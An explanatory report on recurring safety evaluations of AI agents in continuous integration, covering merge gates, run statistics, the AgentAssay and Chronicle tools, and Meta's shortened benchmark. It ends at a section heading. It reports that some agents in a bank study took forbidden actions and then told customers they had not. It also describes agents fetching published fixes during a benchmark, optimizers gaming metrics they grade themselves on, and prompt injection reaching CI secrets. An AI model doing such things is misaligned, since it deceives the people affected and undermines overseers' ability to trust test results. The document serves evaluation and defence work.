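# Recurring safety evaluations of AI agents, in continuous integration and on the saved state of deployed agents

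## What recurring agent evaluation is

An AI agent is a language model together with the instructions, tools, memory and surrounding software that let it act over several steps, such as reading files, searching the web, sending a message or changing a record in a database. An evaluation runs the agent on a set of tasks or scenarios and scores the results by a fixed procedure. Recurring evaluation repeats this over the agent's working life and compares each new result with an earlier one, called the baseline. The aim is to catch regressions, which are real declines in behaviour from the baseline, before users encounter them.

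Much of the field's vocabulary appears in Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The transcript is the record of one run, including its messages, tool calls and tool results. The grader is the program, model or person that scores the run. The guide also distinguishes what an agent writes from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, an agent can say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

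Repeating a test would achieve little if the agent stayed the same. Usually it does not.

### The parts of an agent

People tend to call an agent by the name of its model, but that name doesn't specify everything that affects the agent's behaviour. The harness is the software around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tools and manages its context (the text the model can see at a given step). United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes the harness from the environment, the world in which the agent does its task. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) lists four components (model, harness, tools and environment) and argues that behaviour depends on all of them together. When repeating a test, it helps to separate the things that can change while the model's name stays the same: the instructions, the harness, the tools,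 the memory, the serving infrastructure and the outside world.

A single instruction can make a model give far more harmful answers. Jackson and Khan, of Canada's Vector Institute, showed four commercial models some examples of reckless financial advice and then asked about unrelated matters, such as a nephew whose throat felt strange after eating peanuts. With the examples alone, at most 6% of any model's answers were harmful. When they added one line telling the model to prioritise the pattern of the earlier examples, the rate rose to 78% for Grok-3-mini and 83% for Gemini-3-flash, but only to 11% for Claude-3-haiku. The models are small and no longer current, and each figure rests on 18 answers, but the increases for Grok and Gemini are too large to be noise.

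The evidence on harnesses is more mixed. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) ran four open-weight models (which anyone may download and run) through five harnesses in a simulated bank and checked whether they followed its conduct rules. One model handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a second copy of it reviewed every action before execution, and 82.1% when it could reach the policy manual only through a search tool. Another model's results differed by at most 1.9 points across the five harnesses. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) also reran the same agent with nothing changed, a control that most such comparisons lack. On 45 hard coding tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as a plain rerun. There were exceptions. With one model, the harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below its two rivals, apparently because it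 does not continue answers that hit the length limit. With another model, it scored 14 points above one of those rivals.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) pools scores from many benchmarks and estimates that the range due to the choice of model is about five times the range due to the choice of harness. The model therefore matters more on average, but a team runs one particular pairing of model and harness, and the harness may change substantially within a week. Liu and Han cite a count of more than two releases a day for popular harnesses.

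Violation rates in Huyut's bank also varied with tools and memory. Agents broke a rule in 17.1% of cases when the search tool failed to return a relevant section of the manual, compared with 10.3% when it succeeded. Adding eighty harmless entries of customer history to the agent's context, as a long memory, raised the violation rate from 9.6% to 11.1%. The effect is small, but a deployed agent collects such entries through normal use, without anyone deciding to change the agent.

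Serving infrastructure is the machines and software that run the model. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, reports in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that it traced many complaints about poor scores to wrong sampling settings. It then found widespread differences between its own service and other companies' copies of the same model, and published a checking tool in response. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes applying an earlier version of that tool to the serving program vLLM. Moonshot's own service had made more than a thousand tool calls without a malformed request, but the first attempt on vLLM did far worse. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that hosts of the same open model also differ in speed and in how much text they accept.

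Closed models have a similar problem. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the programming interface (API) and through the chat product. Scores were 3.4 points higher on average through the API. Providers do not generally disclose which exact version answers in the chat product, so part of the gap may come from different models under one name. Either way, somebody who knows only the model's name cannot rely on its API score to describe the chat product.

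The result can also depend on things outside the agent, such as websites, search results, other companies' services and the current date. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix for the bug from the code-hosting site GitHub in 71% of their attempts. The same agents would have faced a harder test if the fix had not yet been online. Liu and Han discarded those early runs and cut the network connection.

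### Continuous integration, and what agents do to it

Software teams have rerun their tests automatically for decades, through a practice called continuous integration (CI). When a developer proposes a change to the code, a server starts a clean machine, copies the code onto it, runs the tests and reports which passed. A test whose failure blocks the change is called a merge gate.

All this assumes that the same code with the same input gives the same result, which rarely needs stating for ordinary software. Under that assumption, if a test passed yesterday and fails on the proposed version, the proposed change broke something. Some tests do pass and fail with no change to the code. Programmers call these tests flaky and treat the flakiness as a defect to remove. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) cites research that puts flaky failures at 2–16% of test failures in large projects.

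Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that an agent can pass a test in one run and fail it in the next, even though the system has not changed. This is normal for agents because a language model usually produces text by drawing each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a set of weighted options. The agent acts on that text, and the result enters its context and affects what it draws next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation by running each of twelve configurations ten times on 500 coding tasks, for a total of 60,000 task runs. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed in score by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

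Bjarnason and colleagues found that the variation remained even when they set the temperature, the parameter that controls randomness in sampling, to zero. Rounding in parallel arithmetic and the way servers batch requests still lead to different tokens.

A failed agent test therefore does not by itself show that the preceding change caused the failure. The test machine may also have changed, since GitHub updates the preinstalled software on its standard CI machines every week.

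### What starts an evaluation

Five kinds of event, or triggers, set off a recurring evaluation.

- A proposed change. Somebody edits the agent's instructions, tools or harness, and the evaluation runs before the edit takes effect.
- The clock. A scheduled run starts every night or every day, whether or not anyone knows of a change.
- A new model or a provider update. The team is considering a newer model, or the provider has altered the one in service, possibly without notice.
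- A change in the agent's saved state. The agent has written new memories, or a user has installed a new skill, while the code stayed as it was.
- A reported incident. Something went wrong in use, and the team turns the case into a test that stays in the set from then on.

One setup often combines several of these. In an example workflow for its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic runs the tests whenever the agent's instruction file or skills change and every night at 2 a.m., and asks the team responsible for an incident to write a test for it.

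### Exported state

Exported state is a copy of what a deployed agent has accumulated or received, including material its developers never wrote. It comes in three kinds. Settings and skills determine what the agent may do and how it does it. A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads when a task needs it. Memory is the notes the agent keeps from one session to the next. Transcripts record what the agent did.

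Somebody has to export these because a CI server has no access to the live agent. On GitHub, a CI job normally gets a new virtual machine, which copies the code repository and runs the tests. Anything the agent has accumulated on a user's laptop or a company server is missing unless somebody copies it over.

Claude Code's file layout shows which parts of an agent a CI test can reach. According to Anthropic, a team can keep shared settings, skills and instructions in the repository, where a CI test will find them. The test won't find personal settings and skills, the agent's automatic memory or the transcripts, because these are in a folder in each user's home directory. By default, Claude Code deletes most transcripts after 30 days but keeps the memory files, so a team investigating an incident from two months ago needs transcripts it copied before they were deleted. Transcripts are also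 unencrypted. If the agent reads a file of passwords, the passwords end up in the transcript and in any export that doesn't remove them. But a transcript can also hold the system prompt, tool definitions and request settings, which makes it good evidence of how the agent was set up at the time.

Some teams scan the files in these copies every night, and others start a test agent from the copies or re-run old conversations with a new model.

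### Chance, false alarms and missed regressions

Since an agent's results vary, a pass rate is an estimate. If a share p of n independent runs pass, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

and the true rate lies within about two standard errors of the measured one in 95 cases out of 100. Take an agent that passes 40 of 50 runs. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or 5.7 points, so the 80% is uncertain by about 11 points either way. Halving that takes four times as many runs. Comparing two such results is harder still, because both are uncertain: with 50 runs on each side, the difference between them is uncertain by about 16 points, and a fall from 80% to 70% could easily be chance.

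The formula assumes that every run of a task has the same chance of success. Real test sets mix tasks that the agent nearly always passes with tasks that it nearly always fails, so its scores vary less across repeated runs of the whole set. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents solved an average of 31.4% of the 500 tasks. The formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points, but the agent's scores over ten runs of the set had a standard deviation of 1.0 point. The formula can also underestimate the variation if a shared fault, such as a machine short of memory, makes many task runs fail together, because the runs are then not independent.

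A team that acts on such numbers can raise a false alarm, concluding that the agent has regressed when it has not, or it can miss a real regression. With a fixed number of runs, a stricter threshold for declaring a regression reduces false alarms but increases missed regressions. Reducing both requires more runs, or runs that yield more information.

Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a 10-point drop with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss takes about 100 runs per scenario. Fifty scenarios then need 5,000 runs. At $5 to $15 for a complex run, one check costs $25,000 to $75,000. *AgentAssay* therefore allows a third verdict, inconclusive.

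False alarms add up when a test is repeated. A nightly test with a 5% false alarm rate will raise about 18 false alarms a year on an agent that never changes. If the test covers fifty independent scenarios, each with that false alarm rate, at least one will raise a false alarm on 92% of nights. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), which discusses coding agents at Google, advises teams to track pass rates over batches of runs rather than block a change because of a single run.

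### Quality and safety

A quality evaluation measures how well the agent does its job, such as whether its code works or its answer is right. A team can weigh a loss of a few points against other things. A safety evaluation checks whether the agent does something it must not do, such as leaking personal data or making a forbidden payment. Jackson and Khan contrast an analytics agent that reports a wrong number, which somebody may still catch, with an agent that has access to email or financial systems and can do irreversible damage in seconds. The acceptable rate for failures of the second kind may be close to zero.

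These failures are also often rare, so a small test can easily miss them. Suppose an agent leaks data in one run out of 1,000. Fifty test runs will show no leaks 95% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If it handles 10,000 requests a day once deployed, the same agent will leak about ten times daily. The standard error doesn't help when no failures are observed, because the formula then gives an uncertainty of zero. A better calculation shows that 50 clean runs are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%. A single observed leak, however, proves that the agent can leak, whatever its average failure rate.

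Some safety failures are common. The agents in Huyut's bank broke a rule in roughly one case in ten, mostly because they miscounted days when the rule required them to count. Huyut counted violations separately from over-refusals, cases in which the agent failed to do something required. Without the second count, an agent that did nothing would get a perfect score.

Grading also needs more care. In 26% of the violations, the agent carried out the forbidden action and sent the customer a message denying it. A grader that read only the conversation would have recorded these cases as correct refusals.

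Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only about 7–8% of tests addressed security, privacy, performance and similar requirements, rather than whether the agent does its task.

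## Testing each proposed change before it is merged

A developer normally changes an agent by editing a copy of its files and opening a pull request, which asks colleagues to merge the edit into the shared version. CI then runs the ordinary tests, which show whether the code still works but not whether the agent still behaves well. *Use your eval as a CI gate with Agents CLI* (eliasecchig, 2026) points out that a one-line change to the instructions can make an agent's answers worse while every ordinary test passes. The checks required before a merge therefore have to include running the agent.

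### From proposed change to verdict

Agents CLI is Google's command-line tool for building, evaluating and deploying agents. In the setup that eliasecchig describes for version 1.13.0, a pull request starts an evaluation, which runs the agent on a set of prompts and scores each reply. The team sets a threshold, the lowest mean score it will accept on a metric, such as 4 out of 5. If the mean reaches the threshold, the program exits with code 0 and CI allows the merge. Otherwise it exits with code 1 and CI blocks the merge. CI servers already treat any exit code other than 0 as a failure, so they need no special support for agents.

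A mean score is a reasonable gate for quality but a poor one for safety, because one serious failure barely lowers it. On a scale from 1 to 5, nineteen perfect replies and one that scores 1 for leaking a customer's data average 4.8. GitLab's *How to design a decision-grade pilot for agentic AI* separates thresholds, which vary with the risk of the task, from hard gates, which an agent must pass however well it does otherwise. For example, an agent that fixes a vulnerability by bypassing an approval rule fails. This advice is about trials of new agents, but it also applies to testing proposed changes.

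Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* gives an example of such a check. An insurer's instruction file for Claude Code tells the agent not to log the full text of requests and responses, because they can contain personal data. A pull request that shortens the file removes this instruction. The removal looks safe because a skill and an automatic script already keep any field tagged as personal out of the logs.

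The pull request changes the instruction file, so the evaluation starts. The workflow copies the tests to a separate folder and restores the insurer's code as it stood before an earlier task. It deletes the tests from the restored code so that the agent doesn't find them, then adds the proposed instructions. Claude Code is given the earlier task again, which is to add logging to the page that shows the status of a claim. Five checks then run on the result. The code passes its own tests and the style check, the agent has removed no line from the existing tests, and the insurer's policy script finds no tagged field in the logs. The fifth check, which looks for whole responses in the logs, fails. The agent has logged an untagged free-text field that holds a customer's name and phone number in the test data. CI blocks the merge, the reviewer sees the log entry, and the removed line goes back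 into the instruction file.

The policy script passed because it looked only for tags. A check of what the agent had written to the log caught the leak.

This gate runs each test once and requires all of them to pass. Because an agent's behavior varies between runs, the gate will often block a harmless change. Anthropic recommends 20 to 50 tests and says that a suite of that size may use a lower pass threshold.

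Software can also propose changes. In a November 2026 post about Foundry, its platform for building and running agents, Microsoft describes a loop that starts on a schedule or after an alert. Software samples recent conversations, people label them, and an optimizer searches for better instructions, skills, tool descriptions or models. Release automation then opens a pull request with the selected candidate, and an engineer reviews it. The candidate goes into service only if it passes a held-out regression suite (tests that the optimizer did not use in its search). Holding out these tests matters because a search through many variants tends to find one that happens to do well on the cases used in the search. Similarly, Melnyk and Dai (2026) write in *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent* that whatever proposes a fix must not grade it, because an optimizer that grades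 itself learns to game the metric.

A test result applies only to the version tested, and a team can easily put a different version into service. Foundry by default sends users to an agent's latest version, so creating a candidate can expose it to users before any test has run. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* advises teams to pin the serving version before creating a candidate, then note the candidate's exact version number and promote that version. An example pipeline from the data company Snowflake has a related problem, which its guide acknowledges. The pipeline promotes a new agent only if two evaluations pass, but by then it has already replaced the shared data definitions that the agent queries. If an evaluation fails, the old agent stays in service but uses the new definitions.

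Some published examples test even later. The sample workflow in Microsoft's *Evaluation GitHub Action* starts after a change is merged into the main branch. It can still stop a bad version from reaching users if deployment waits for the result, but other developers will already be building on the change.

### Keeping credentials away from the agent

Testing an agent means running it with whatever access the CI machine provides. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) warns that everything in a GitHub workflow shares a single trust domain by default, so an agent that has a bug, or that follows instructions planted in its input (a prompt injection), could read authentication secrets and contact any server. This is a real risk in a merge gate, because the agent's input includes the proposed change, which a stranger may have written.

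The usual remedy is to split the workflow into jobs, each with its own permissions. In GitHub's design for agents that work on repositories, the job that runs the agent can read the repository but not write to it. The agent writes its requests to a file, which a second job scans for leaked secrets and malicious code. Other jobs, which have write permission, post a comment or open a pull request only after this scan. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, teams can also limit how many operations of each kind these jobs perform. A compromised agent can't change the repository directly, but it can still request a harmful change, so protection depends on the quality of the scan and the limits.

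An evaluation can be split in much the same way, into checking, running and reporting. Microsoft's *Evals in CI* documents one such pipeline. Its checking jobs confirm that every changed agent file has a matching test and that the test files are well formed. These jobs need no secrets. A separate job runs the agent and has a token for the model service. Microsoft prefers a short-lived token with narrow permissions for this job, and the pipeline rejects GitHub's older "classic" personal tokens.

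This protection reduces coverage. GitHub withholds secrets from workflows that start from a fork, which is a copy of the repository under somebody else's account. The pipeline therefore runs the agent on a fork's pull request only after a maintainer has moved the change to a trusted branch. Until then, an outsider's pull request can pass the checks even though the changed agent has not been run.

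Microsoft's *Waza agent evals* workflow, from another repository, splits the work into separate jobs for checking secrets, choosing which agents to test, running them and posting a comment. But the file grants the whole workflow permission to write to pull requests, so the job that runs the agents gets it too, though only the comment job needs it. Declaring the permission on the comment job alone would fix this.

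The same workflow also handles failures that have nothing to do with the agent. When eight evaluations started at once, some hit the model service's rate limit, ended in under two seconds and appeared as low scores. The workflow now runs at most three at a time. If it detects an infrastructure fault, it retries up to twice, and if the fault persists, it reports no score. Strands Agents' *Command-line interface* makes a similar distinction with exit codes: 1 for a failed evaluation, 2 for bad input and 3 for an unexpected error while running.

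Even when the jobs are split, the one that runs the agent usually still needs a secret key to the model service, as in the examples from Microsoft and Anthropic. Anthropic's workflow allows the agent only to read files, edit them and run one test command. A separate key with a small budget would also limit the loss.

### Why a threshold on twenty runs misleads

The CI example in the Strands Agents documentation uses a single bar of 0.85. Suppose a team applies a bar of 85% to 20 runs of its agent, so that 17 must pass. The agent has a true pass rate of 90%, and somebody proposes a change that lowers it to 80%. The chance that the worse agent gets through is

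P(X ≥ 17) = Σ C(20, k) · 0.8^k · 0.2^(20 − k), summed over k = 17 to 20,

which comes to 41%. If the change is harmless and the rate is still 90%, the gate blocks it 13% of the time. More runs help, though slowly at first:

| Runs | Agent that fell to 80% still passes | Unchanged 90% agent is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41% | 13% |
| 50 | 19% | 12% |
| 100 | 13% | 4% |
| 200 | 4% | 1% |

Developers can make this worse without meaning to by rerunning failed checks, a natural response to noisy agent tests. If a team allows three attempts and accepts any pass, the agent that fell to 80% gets through 80% of the time. Retries after an infrastructure fault, as in the Waza workflow, don't have this effect as long as the fault is unrelated to the agent's performance.

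The table assumes a fixed bar. Often a team wants to know whether the new version is worse than the old one, and it has to measure both. For true rates p₁ and p₂, the number of runs needed for each version is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where z₁ depends on the accepted rate of false alarms and z₂ on the power, the chance of detecting a real difference. For a two-sided test with 5% false alarms and 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. Telling 90% from 80% then takes 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200 runs per version. Telling 90% from 85% takes almost 700.

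A team can sometimes do better by giving both versions the same tasks and looking only at the tasks whose result changed. If the edit had no effect, a changed result is as likely to be a gain as a loss, so if five results changed, all five would be losses in only 1 of 32 cases. This works best when the agent's result on each task is fairly stable, because otherwise random changes in both directions hide the real ones.

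Averages can also conceal changes that cancel out. Snowflake's *Evaluate and Gate a Lending Agent with Cortex Agent Evaluations* compares three versions of an agent for a fictional British lender on 40 questions. Richer instructions in one version fixed four targeted failures but broke retrieval on two tiers of the test, and average answer correctness moved by only 0.024. Averages moved by up to 0.03 between identical runs, so a gate on the average could not have told this change from noise. The agent's path to an answer was much less stable than the averages, and between identical runs it changed which tools it called on 11 of the 40 questions. In eight cases the baseline agent reached a correct answer by the wrong path, which matters in lending because the same path may give a wrong answer next time. These are mostly measures of quality, but the lesson is even more important for safety,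 because forbidden actions often occur in the path rather than in the final answer.

A sensible first step is to measure how much scores vary between identical runs. Microsoft's *Build regression testing pipelines to detect agent drift*, a training page about a fictional retailer, suggests that if they vary by one point, the gate should block a drop of more than two points. The page's sample code shows, probably unintentionally, that a gate with such a margin can approve a new version whose eight scores are all lower than the baseline. If the team makes this version the new baseline, the next one can lose another two points. Foundry's loop updates its baseline after each promotion, so a team using it would benefit from keeping one old version as a second reference.

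Testing on a large enough sample is expensive. One pass through Snowflake's 40 questions costs about $12, and Microsoft advises against running its evaluation action on every commit. Some teams shrink the test set for frequent runs, as Meta did with its analytics agent. Another approach is to stop testing once the evidence is strong enough.

### AgentAssay: repeated trials with a third verdict

*AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj's framework from March 2026, takes the second approach. For each scenario, it first replaces the single pass rate with a 95% Wilson interval, a range of plausible true rates that works well with small samples. The verdict is pass if the whole interval lies at or above the bar, fail if the whole interval lies below it, and inconclusive if the bar falls inside the interval.

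Bhardwaj gives the example of an agent that passes 90% of its runs against a threshold of 85%. After 50 runs, the result is inconclusive because the interval, from about 79% to 96%, includes 85%. It is still inconclusive after 100 runs, and the lower end rises just above 85% only at 200. Twenty runs can never be enough to meet this threshold, because even 20 passes out of 20 give a lower end of 84%.

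When AgentAssay compares an agent with an earlier version, it reports a regression if the measured drop is both statistically significant and at least as large as the smallest drop the team cares about. The second condition keeps trivial changes from blocking a merge. But if the team sets the minimum at 10 points and the agent has become exactly 10 points worse, the measured drop will be below 10 points about half the time, regardless of the number of runs. Bhardwaj's theorem guarantees that such a drop will be detected with the chosen power, but the guarantee holds only for the significance test by itself. With enough runs, the missed cases are reported as inconclusive, not as passes, so a person still looks at them. Even so, a team that wants to catch 10-point drops reliably should set the minimum lower, at perhaps 5.

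The saving in runs comes mainly from sequential testing. A team that checks an ordinary significance test after every run, and stops as soon as the result is significant, will raise far too many false alarms. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test keeps a running score of how much better one hypothesis explains the results than the other, and stops when the score reaches a limit. The team can check the score after every run because the limits account for repeated checks.

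For example, a test might compare the hypotheses that an agent passes 90% of the time and that it passes only 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss. A pass is slightly more likely from the 90% agent, so each pass changes the score by ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.118. A failure is twice as likely from the 80% agent, so each failure adds ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.693, which cancels out about six passes. The test accepts the agent when the score falls to −2.25 and rejects it when the score rises to 2.89. Starting from zero, twenty passes in a row are enough to accept the agent, and five failures in a row are enough to reject it.

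Bhardwaj's worked example for this case gives an average of 52 runs for a good agent and 34 for a bad one, but his formulas give about 54 for both. A fixed test of one version against a known 90% rate would need about 100 runs, so sequential testing saves roughly half. It saves more when the agent is far from the boundary, for example when it passes every time.

The gate then combines the scenario results, and the suite fails if any scenario fails. To keep false alarms from adding up, AgentAssay applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With fifty results, the lowest p-value must be below 0.001 to count as a failure. The gate exits with code 0 for a pass, 1 for a fail and 2 for an inconclusive result, which goes to a person for review. A suite that exercises too little of the agent also exits with code 2 and goes to a person. One measure of coverage is the share of the agent's tools that the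 tests trigger. CI servers will treat code 2 as a failure unless the team configures it as a warning.

For CI, Bhardwaj recommends sequential testing with a cap of 30 runs per scenario, which he considers enough to detect drops of 15 percentage points or more. That seems optimistic for comparing two measured versions, because his own formula gives about 106 runs of each to detect a fall from 90% to 75% with a 10% chance of missing it.

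AgentAssay also tries to learn more from each run than whether it passed. The transcript shows which tools the agent called, how many steps it took, how long its answer was, whether it recovered from errors and what the run cost. AgentAssay turns these features into a list of 14 numbers, a "behavioural fingerprint", and tests whether the average fingerprint has changed. This can reveal a change before it affects the pass rate. But the test also flags improvements, such as an agent learning to finish in fewer steps, so somebody has to judge whether the new behaviour is worse.

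AgentAssay can also run some of its checks on stored traces, its term for transcripts, without running the agent again. A team can use these checks to find tools that its agent never called, or to check old behaviour against a new rule. Bhardwaj counts not rerunning the agent as a 100% saving, which is fair here. The checks don't replace a test of the proposed change, though, because a trace from before an edit to the agent's instructions only records what the agent did under the old ones.

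The experiments covered five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in three scenarios: online shopping, customer support and writing code. They took 7,605 runs and cost $227, or about three cents a run. Sequential testing reduced the number of runs by 78%, and fingerprints had 86% power to detect changes where pass/fail results had none. The 78% saving is well above the 50% that theory predicts for a borderline agent, but would be consistent with agents that passed nearly every time. The complex runs in Bhardwaj's cost estimate are more than a hundred times as expensive and can vary in more ways, so the savings on them may be different.

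### Chronicle: turning an incident into a test

After an incident, a team usually wants to know whether a proposed fix would have prevented it, which is a narrower question than how often the agent fails. Suppose a customer asked to trade about $1,000 worth of a stock, and the agent mistook the amount for a number of shares and sold 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. Somebody has since added a limit to the trading tool, and the team wants to know whether it would have stopped that order. Running the agent again may not answer this, because the model may not repeat the mistake.

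Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, describe a tool that records an agent's run at its boundaries, the points where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or decides which step comes next. These are the places where a second run can diverge from the first. Developers mark each boundary with one line of code. Whenever the run crosses one, Chronicle removes secrets and saves the input, the output and details such as the model version.

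In a full replay, every boundary returns its recorded output. The run repeats exactly and calls no model, but it tests only the code between the boundaries. In a cut-point replay, the developer chooses some boundaries to run live with new code, and the others return their recorded output. For the share sale, Chronicle returns the model's recorded first reply, which contains the faulty order. The trading tool then runs live, followed by the second model call. The test fails with the old tool because the sale goes through, and passes with the new limit because the tool rejects the order. The team commits the recording and the test to the repository, and CI runs them on each later change.

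Programmers have long replaced parts of a program with stand-ins that return fixed answers. The choice of parts matters here because if the trading tool also returned its recorded result, the new limit would never run, and the test would report the bad sale whether or not anyone had fixed the tool. Chawla and Koul tried this as a comparison, and it rejected both the faulty and the repaired code in every case.

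Their benchmark has six recorded failures:

- a refund whose amount came from the order number
- an invoice in the wrong currency
- the oversized share sale
- an email to too wide an audience
- a payout to a substituted account
- the deletion of a production file

These are all harmful actions, so this is one of the few tools in the area with direct evidence about safety. In all six cases, the cut-point test failed on the faulty code and passed on both the repaired code and a harmless edit. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, the repairs and the tests together, so the result shows that the mechanism works but not how many faults it would find in other people's agents.

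A second, harder experiment used 192 small variations of the repaired tools, such as changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to", and counted how many the tests caught. They caught 51. Of the other 141, 110 could not be caught by any test built from these recordings, because the recorded input either never reached the altered code or led to the same decision. The remaining 31 changed details that the tests deliberately ignore, such as a status label. None of the missed variations let the recorded harmful action through. However, each recording covers only one input, so if somebody raised the limit on trades considerably, the test would still pass as long as the new limit blocked the recorded order.

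Recording adds a median of 23 microseconds per crossing, or 0.008% of a model call that takes 300 milliseconds. Chawla and Koul also timed 50 calls to a small local model with recording and 50 without. The calls with recording took an average of 91 milliseconds longer, out of about three seconds, which was well within the normal variation. One cut-point pass over all six incidents takes 3.6 milliseconds.

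These times and the perfect repeatability depend on using a fixed program in place of the model in all six agents. Twenty full replays came out identical, which shows that the replay software is consistent, but the benchmark did not test it with a real model. Using one would matter most in the cut-point tests, where the second model call runs live, because that call would cost money and its result could vary. The six agents also have only three steps each, with no loops or retries.

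In longer runs, Chronicle stops the replay with an error if new code crosses a recorded boundary more or fewer times than the original did, and the team has to record the incident again. It does not detect when the same crossings happen in a different order. A call that nobody marked as a boundary runs live and can change the result unnoticed. A live tool that deletes files or moves money will do so for real unless the team points it at a sandbox.

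AgentAssay and Chronicle suit different changes. Somebody who edits the agent's instructions needs repeated trials, because the edit changes what the model tends to do and any recorded replies came from the old instructions. Somebody who edits a permission check or a tool can use a replay, which isolates the fault in the code and gives the same result each time, provided that no model runs live. Repeated trials, unlike a replay, can estimate how often the model will attempt a bad trade, but if it attempts one only once in a thousand runs, they will hardly ever exercise the limit that is supposed to stop it. For a serious incident, it makes sense to use a replay to show that the limit works and repeated trials to see how often the agent depends on it. OpenAI's deployment simulation uses recorded conversations to see how a new model would continue them.

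### Changes that arrive without a commit

A merge gate runs when someone opens a pull request, so it doesn't test changes that reach the agent without a commit. Bhardwaj opens with an invented example that his own gate would miss. An agent routes 93% of support tickets correctly on Monday, but only 71% by Wednesday, after the provider updates the model without notice.

Outside services can cause the same thing. In Microsoft's training example, the imaginary retailer's agent falls from completing 82% of tasks to 77% over ten days because a product catalogue has begun to limit how many requests it accepts. Changes in the agent's saved state also bypass the gate, as do changes in what users ask for. Microsoft lists a surge in a new type of request among the causes to rule out before anyone adjusts the agent.

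A commit can change an agent's behavior without triggering the tests. Anthropic's example workflow runs only on pull requests that change the instruction file, the agent's configuration folder or the tests. If a developer changes a tool's code elsewhere in the repository, the agent may behave differently, but the workflow won't run. Adding more folders to the trigger solves this but makes the workflow run more often.

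A test can also fail because of a change made outside the pull request. Anthropic's workflow installs the newest release of Claude Code each time it runs. If a new release makes a test fail, the failure appears on whichever pull request is open, and its author may waste time looking for a mistake that isn't there. The Waza workflow pins the version of its testing tool and upgrades it deliberately. Pinning the harness version in the same way would make failures easier to trace, but the gate would then test an older harness than the one users have if theirs updates automatically.

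Retesting the merged version on a schedule closes part of this gap. If a version passed when it was merged but fails repeatedly a week later, with the same tests and files, the cause is probably outside the repository.

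## Choosing a smaller test set for frequent runs: Meta's analytics agent

Running the same evaluation every day soon becomes expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports the costs of running agents on public benchmarks. The median cost of one pass through 50 coding tasks was $163, so running them every night for a year would cost almost $60,000. The most expensive run, on 165 questions for general-purpose assistants, cost $2,829.

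Meta faced this problem with an agent that answers questions about data and has tens of thousands of users a month. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) describes how the team shortened its main benchmark, which measures quality rather than safety. The benchmark has 519 questions written by the company's analysts, and an automated grader marks each answer as a pass or a fail. One run takes about three hours. She and Lin collected 574 runs over 52 days, or about 11 a day. They calibrated shorter tests on the 287 runs from the first 28 days and evaluated them on the 287 later runs. This split matches real use, because a team choosing questions for its next run has only past results to go on.

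### Four ways to run fewer questions

The simplest way is random sampling. The team draws, say, 200 questions at random and reports the share that pass.

Another method is to reuse old verdicts, which She and Lin call caching. If a question has nearly always passed or nearly always failed over the past seven days, the method reuses that verdict instead of running the question again. The team sets a limit on how much the results may disagree. With a 10% limit, for example, the method skips a question if at least 90% of its recent results agree.

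A fixed subset is a set of questions that the team chooses once and uses in every run. She and Lin sort all 519 questions by difficulty, divide the list into equal groups, one for each question they want in the subset, and take the middle question from each group. The subset then covers the whole range from easy to hard.

Adaptive testing chooses each question in light of the answers so far, as some computer-based exams do. It relies on item response theory, a branch of exam statistics that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions from the same table of results. The simplest version is the Rasch model, in which the chance of a pass is

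p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

where θ is the agent's ability in this run and β is the difficulty of the question. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%.

A question tells the tester most when its result is hardest to predict. In the Rasch model, the information from a question is p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%. Suppose three questions are left and the test starts by assuming an ability of 0:

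| Question | Difficulty | Chance of a pass | Information at the start | If the agent passes the medium question | If it fails the medium question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −2 | 88% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Medium | 0 | 50% | 0.25 | | |
| Hard | 1.5 | 18% | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

The test runs the medium question first. If the agent passes, the ability estimate rises to about 0.4 (assuming abilities follow a standard normal distribution), and the test runs the hard question next because it is now the more informative of the remaining two. If the agent fails, the estimate falls to about −0.4 and the test runs the easy question next.

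Because the test selects questions that the agent has an even chance of passing, its pass rate on them is a poor estimate of its score on the full benchmark. The method therefore estimates the full score by adding the verdicts on the questions it ran to the predicted chances of passing the questions it did not run.

She and Lin also tried a richer model that gives each run several abilities and lets each question depend on them to different degrees. For instance, an agent might be good at finding the right table but poor at working with dates.

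### How close the shorter tests came

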